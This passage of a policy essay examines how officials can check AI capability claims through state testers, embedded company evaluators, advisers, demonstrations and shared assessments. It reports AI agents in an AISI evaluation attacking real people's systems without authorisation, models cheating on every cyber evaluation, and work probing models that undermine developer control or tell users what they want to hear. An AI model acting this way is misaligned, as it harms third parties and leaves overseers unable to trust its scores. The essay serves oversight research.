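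Bessent is a finance minister who was describing a weapons rule on television, so it would be unfair to read his words as if a lawyer had drafted them. But others were already repeating them. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, changed "involved" to "in charge", which Bessent had not promised in any of his versions. Udinmwen also noted, nine days after the summit, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

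The Lima promise was better drafted. It covered only nuclear weapons, but nobody has to argue about whether a nuclear launch is "major".

### How would anyone know?

Any version of the military understanding would be very hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and a seismic station can record an explosion, but neither can show whether an officer read a computer's recommendation before accepting it. A drone under close human control one day could choose its own targets the next, after a software change. Inspectors would need to see command records, which armed forces guard very closely.

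Each government would therefore have to take the other's word, and either could make the promise without intending to keep it. Leaders might also be sincerely wrong about their own side. For example, if generals report that a human approves every strike, the president may not know that each approval takes three seconds.

### Is political will enough?

By the end of November 2026, the two countries had agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel. According to Bessent, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Agreeing to these measures required no familiarity with AI test results. The two countries had not said publicly which incidents to report or what the minimum guardrails were, and deciding either requires some knowledge of what AI systems can do.

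The trade negotiations followed a pattern similar to that of the AI talks, so ignorance of AI may not be what limits the AI talks. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders made progress on tariffs while disputes over rare earths and chip exports stayed unresolved. Negotiators can understand a dispute over rare earths without interpreting an AI benchmark. Governments usually settle easy matters first, and in AI the technically difficult questions are often politically difficult too.

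The record of 2026 gives some support to the view that leaders need no technical knowledge, because presidents supply the political will and experts work out the details. Four months after Trump and Xi agreed to talk, their governments had agreed on an incident channel, whereas a year of talks under Biden had produced one meeting and one sentence about nuclear weapons. Hass argues that two leaders create an expectation of progress when they announce a dialogue and know they will soon meet again. Waiting for the experts can also go badly, as it did in Eisenhower's test-ban talks.

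The argument works better for starting talks than for finishing them. Biden and Xi also had enough will to order talks, but the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president. The Asia Society briefing argues that leaders who endorse talks without building institutions to carry them out get "a channel, not a process". Another possible explanation is that leaders were less committed, and one case isn't enough to decide between the two.

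The bigger difficulty is that some of the "details" are political decisions. An engineer can explain how a targeting system works, but has no authority to decide whether a week of automated strikes is acceptable once a general has ordered the offensive. If the presidents leave the definition of "major" to the experts, the experts will have to guess what their leaders want or send the question back. So leaders can do without most of the technical knowledge, but they need advisers who can tell them which questions they must decide themselves.

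Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time. Their officials could find out beforehand how much the two sides actually agreed in Shenzhen. Each delegation would receive the same short list of cases, such as the ship's gun and the week-long offensive, and separately write down which ones the understanding forbids. If their answers differed, the leaders would know what they still had to discuss.

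## What has been tried to give officials a check of their own

Two delegations can use a written list of cases to check whether they agreed on a rule, but not to find out what an AI system can do. Governments, companies and charities have tried several ways to help officials find that out more directly. Most of these efforts are only a few years old, and the evidence that they improve decisions comes mainly from single cases.

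### Governments that run their own tests

A state evaluator gives ministers an alternative to the developer's account of its own model. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. AISI's mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI says it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. That year Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that became CAISI.

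The Zero Energy test is an example of what a government can learn this way. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For the next three months, officials who repeated this claim were relying mainly on OpenAI's own account.

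AISI then tested the model on Zero Energy, a network that OpenAI had not designed. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time AISI ran it on the network, so the network was not too easy. The result supports OpenAI's claim but doesn't fully confirm it, because OpenAI's definition refers to many networks and Zero Energy is only one.

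The test had a visible effect on official advice. On the day AISI published, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC wanted IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The NCSC was already seeing more AI-assisted attacks, so it might have said much the same without the test. But few other cases connect a government's own finding so directly to its own action.

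AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its experts had still expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. A state evaluator can tell a minister what today's model does, but it may not give better warning of what next year's model will do.

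The main objection to state evaluators is that they need the companies' permission. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before the model's launch. AISI describes its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. A company that disliked the results could delay access next time, which may tempt an evaluator to word its findings gently. There is no public evidence that AISI has done so, and a company that shut it out would attract suspicion.

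AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. Britain can therefore check claims about two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, more freely than claims about the best models from its ally, the United States. AISI found that the two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

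AISI expects to run other companies' models, but its Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's. A minister can't yet use them to learn whether Anthropic's or Google's models would do as well. American officials lacked this kind of comparison in June, when they ordered Anthropic's models off the market.

During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software, and tightened its security. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff have to read what a model did before they can trust the score. Evaluators need enough staff and time to deal with both problems, which is difficult when they have four days' access before a launch.

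State evaluators also answer to politicians. CAISI's new head left after four days in April, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would take over. Officials later told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. US cabinet members may still have seen them, but Congress and allied governments lost a check they had been using.

### Evaluators inside the companies

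Another approach is to put independent testers inside the companies. A tester who sees only the finished model can miss how the company trained it, what its staff worry about and which results it left out of its report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors that bank regulators place in banks. Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI.

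Six METR employees started work at Anthropic in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions.

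OpenAI announced its own scheme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

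| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for METR | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Who publishes | METR, and the company has no veto | Each assessor |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |
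| What readers may learn about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | For Apollo Research, the conditions and limitations of its work |

In November, the independent evaluators at Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that Anthropic would be unable to silence the evaluators. This holds for their conclusions but not for all their evidence.

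An official who reads this assessment has to trust METR much as a patient trusts a doctor. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. A second expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but outside experts can't see it.

METR's right to disclose the redactions is valuable because it lets a careful reader know how much is missing. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that right, a report with most of its evidence removed could look the same as one with a few sentences cut. Commenting on METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed milder redactions, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that they didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

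OpenAI's power to ask for delays also has a good purpose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of the company's principles was to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws but harder to justify for a finding that a minister needs before a launch. A state evaluator could receive such findings in confidence before the public does.

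Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than it delivered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that limited access for a limited time does not meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought this access might well meet OpenAI's weaker commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

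Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

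METR's record is partial evidence against the charge that it is too close to AI companies. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". One problem was that Anthropic had used as evidence a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR published this while hoping for further access, which suggests that it was willing to displease the company. But its staff were not yet working in Anthropic's offices, and people may find it harder to criticise those they see every day.

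The shortage of staff may ease, as METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But money won't give METR the authority of a bank supervisor. A bank can't remove its supervisors, because the law put them there, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Amodei's comparison with banking is therefore a good argument for legislation but a weaker one for voluntary access.

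These schemes are too new to have changed any known government decision. Much of the work at OpenAI concerns what models tend to do when nobody is directing them, so it may not help an official who wants to know whether a model can attack a power station. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Embedded evaluators do best on access, but their main weakness is that others can't easily repeat their tests.

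### A dispute about what staff may pass on

On 9 October 2026, a week before METR's arrangement with Anthropic became public, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

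The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

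Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have sensible rules about how staff share secrets with outsiders, and dismissing three people for breaking them can still frighten colleagues who have something legitimate to report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the punishment was fair without seeing what the researchers sent and what their instructions were.

The case matters to officials because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. An outside tester may have the right to read any document about a training run but never learn that one of them describes a worrying result. If staff become afraid to mention it, the tester's report will be honest but incomplete, and the minister who reads it won't know that anything is missing. OpenAI's protocols for its November assessors include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes, so the company has at least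 recognised that such conversations need rules.

### Specialists in ministries and parliaments

State and embedded evaluators both produce reports that someone has to explain to a minister, and a specialist on the minister's own staff can do this better than a generalist. In the earlier chain example, an intermediary who reversed one message in ten lowered the confidence the official should have from 69% to 53%. A specialist who reversed one in fifty would lower it only to 66%, though no adviser can make the original test more accurate.

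It seems easy to find people who want such work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the latest group to join an existing fellowship for people who want to develop AI policy. The group started in the summer of 2026, when that year's alarming models had made the subject more urgent. The number of applicants shows interest, but it is little evidence of how many could assess a test report or would stay in government at government pay.

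Another difficulty is who pays for fellowships. In 2023 *Politico* reported that a group funded largely by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about extreme risks from AI, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards the funder's concerns. Any bias does most harm when lawmakers have no second adviser or don't know who is paying and so can't allow for it. But lawmakers without a fellow may depend on company lobbyists, who also have interests.

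Governments could also keep experts on call. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a reserve corps of civilian technologists who would work for the government for at least 38 days a year, somewhat like military reservists. This arrangement makes sense for AI, because a ministry may need twenty specialists for one week and two for the rest of the year. When CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. They knew the model best, but a government that relies on them is depending on employees of the company whose product it is evaluating.

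Nothing public shows that the commerce secretary consulted the experts he already had at CAISI before the order against Anthropic earlier that month, so having more of them might not have prevented it. Specialists help only if officials must consult them, or at least record why they didn't.

The US Congress once had its own technical adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers from both parties and both chambers. In April 1984 OTA published *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, in which the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, assessed Reagan's proposed missile shield. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it.

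Congress therefore had a public, independent assessment eight months before Edward Teller wrote to Paul Nitze about an X-ray laser the size of a desk. It kept funding the programme anyway, though usually with less than Reagan requested. OTA's advice may have contributed to those cuts, but so did the budget deficit and opposition from Democrats.

In 1995 a new Republican majority closed OTA to save money. Critics had also complained that its studies were slow, often taking 18 months or more. That would be a serious weakness for AI. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an 18-month study that began when models could do one-hour tasks would appear when they could do about 14-hour tasks. A revived OTA could still be useful on subjects that change more slowly, such as how to regulate testing, while a body like CAISI handled individual models.

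### Does a demonstration inform or persuade?

Officials who have no time for reports may still watch a demonstration. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei 2025), a talk based on a colleague's slides, Kevin Wei of RAND explained how RAND's evaluators design tests for policymakers. They choose an AI ability that policymakers will care about and can act on, pick a method, and present the result so that someone with a minute to spare can follow it.

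Wei describes the methods as a ladder, with each step more realistic and more expensive than the last. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, then free-response questions, then long tasks with many steps. Trials that compare people with and without access to a model are at the top. A biological trial might measure how much further novices get in planning an experiment with a model's help. An official worried about terrorists would learn more from this than from an exam score, but the trial takes time, and the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

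Wei's advice on presentation would improve many briefings. A number on its own means little to a policymaker, so he wants testers to explain what kind of harm it relates to and how it compares with a threshold for action. He also warns against comparing each new model only with the last one, because many small increases can add up to a large one without anyone noticing.

The advice on choosing abilities is more open to question. Wei accepts that testers may study abilities that are "not the most concerning in isolation" because they fit policymakers' priorities or existing laws. This is practical, since a warning that nobody can act on may achieve nothing. But if every tester follows the advice, officials will hear a lot about dangers already covered by law and little about new ones. They may then assume that the dangers they hear about most are the biggest risks.

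How useful a demonstration is as evidence depends on how the presenter made it. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model succeeds in 90% of attempts or only 10%. A live first attempt is nine times as likely to succeed with the strong model as with the weak one. But if the presenter makes 20 attempts and shows a film of the best one, the strong model is practically certain to provide a success and the weak model will provide one 88% of the time. A film of a success is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the strong model, which makes it almost useless for telling the two apart, even though it will probably leave a stronger impression than a table would.

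The same film is good evidence of whether an AI can break into a network at all. One genuine success would correct an official who believed it was impossible, however many failures came before it. A demonstration might also correct the parliamentary staffer who thought ChatGPT was good only for recipes. So demonstrations can show people what a model can do at its best, but they tend to mislead them about how dependably it does it. An official can learn more from a demonstration by choosing the task, watching it live and asking how many earlier attempts failed.

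Campaign groups' briefings raise a similar problem. ControlAI measures persuasion by counting the lawmakers who agree to support its campaign. By that count, a briefing that alarmed lawmakers with a mistaken claim could look more successful than one that left them better informed but less alarmed. Wei's talk also treats policy impact as the goal. Neither ControlAI nor Wei tested whether the audience could afterwards tell a sound claim from an unsound one.

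Public hearings have an advantage over private briefings because lawmakers can question the person who ran the tests directly, see how that person handles objections, and hear opponents reply. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, has testified to the US Senate about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Apollo now also works inside OpenAI under terms the company agreed to, and a senator would want to know that before the next hearing.

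### Assessments that rivals can share

All these remedies serve one government at a time. When two governments negotiate, each may have good advice but still distrust the other's, so some people have tried to give both the same assessment.

The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes published research and includes no tests of its own. AISI coordinated the interim edition in 2024, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and China and the United States were among the 30 countries that nominated advisers for the first full edition in 2025. A shared summary lets delegations start from the same definitions and the same list of disagreements. But if both sides cite the report, they are relying on one source, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the facts. The report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview.

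The United Nations has created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. According to the Associated Press, the General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role. The panel had not yet published anything, so the accuracy of its work could not have affected the American vote. The panel may still be useful to the many governments that have no evaluator of their own.

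Joint testing has gone further, but mostly among friendly countries. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now CAISI, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2025, several countries' institutes jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. A network of state evaluators, which does not include China, now meets to agree on methods, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. That same month, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability.

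Two allied governments had tested a Chinese model and reported that it was behind. Their verdict may well be right, but Beijing had little reason to accept it from them. The arrangement was more like the Geneva meetings of 1959, where each side defended its own readings, than the later seismic trials, in which centres in Moscow and Washington analysed the same recordings.

Open-weight models could serve the purpose that natural earthquakes served in those trials. American and Chinese testers could download the same model, agree on the tasks, the token budget and the scoring in advance, and run the test separately, without revealing anything about their secret systems. If their scores differed, they could look for the cause together, and they would learn how much two competent teams can disagree about a model even when both have full access to it.

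Testing open models together could show the two governments whether their methods agree, even though nobody is negotiating about models that trail the leaders by several months. The seismologists studied earthquakes to learn whether their instruments and methods agreed, so that a later dispute about an explosion wouldn't also be about how it was measured. The concern that a shared test of hacking ability could teach each side to hack better is harder to answer. The governments could start with a less sensitive ability, such as whether a model follows instructions over a long task.

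Each government would have its own score, so neither would have to trust a common intermediary, but ministers would still hear their government's score from someone else.

### Asking an AI model to explain

An official can now ask an AI model to explain a difficult report, which could replace the adviser or the one-page note. The model is available at midnight before a summit and can read the full report in seconds, and a minister can ask it a basic question without embarrassment.

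RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on a task of this kind. The systems were given claims about research reports and asked how faithful each claim was to its source. They had to choose among six categories, which allowed for claims that were partly inaccurate, unsupported or inferred, as well as true or false. They chose correctly 48% to 54% of the time.

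This is much better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time, but poor for someone briefing a minister. An answer of "unsupported" gets no credit when the right answer is "partly inaccurate", even though it correctly identifies a problem, so the figure doesn't mean that half of a model's answers to an official would be false. Abdurahaman and colleagues tested basic set-ups and recommended trying newer reasoning models, and scores on tests like this have tended to rise quickly. Officials most need a comparison with human advisers doing the same task, since a busy generalist might score no better.

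The systems also had difficulty writing high-quality complex claims for the test, and people had to correct much of their work. So a model may be safer as a checker than as an author. An official could give it both the briefing note and the full test report, and ask it to list the conditions the note leaves out and quote the exact passage in the report that states each one. For the British minister's sentence on cyber tasks, a good answer would have listed the token cap and the narrow set of exercises. An aide could confirm each passage in a minute or two. The three questions in Salaudeen and colleagues' guide for policymakers would make reasonable instructions for the model.

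The way an official words a request also matters, because AISI found that wording affects how far a model tells users what they want to hear. A minister who writes "this shows the model is dangerous, doesn't it?" may get agreement, and may get a better answer by asking what the test supports. Friedman found a similar weakness in security officials, who tended to believe whatever claim was in the question.

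A chatbot's explanation may also involve a conflict of interest. An official who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI's "Critical" rating, or Claude about Anthropic's safeguards, is using a product made by the company under discussion. The answer may not be biased, but an official would check a human adviser for the same conflict. Using another company's model, or an open-weight one on the government's own computers, reduces the problem.

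In a negotiation, both delegations might use AI models to summarize the same test report. If they used the same model, both summaries would probably contain the same mistakes, so a match between them would be weak evidence that they were accurate. American and Chinese officials are more likely to use different models, and could exchange summaries before they met. Any differences would give them a reason to read the original report.
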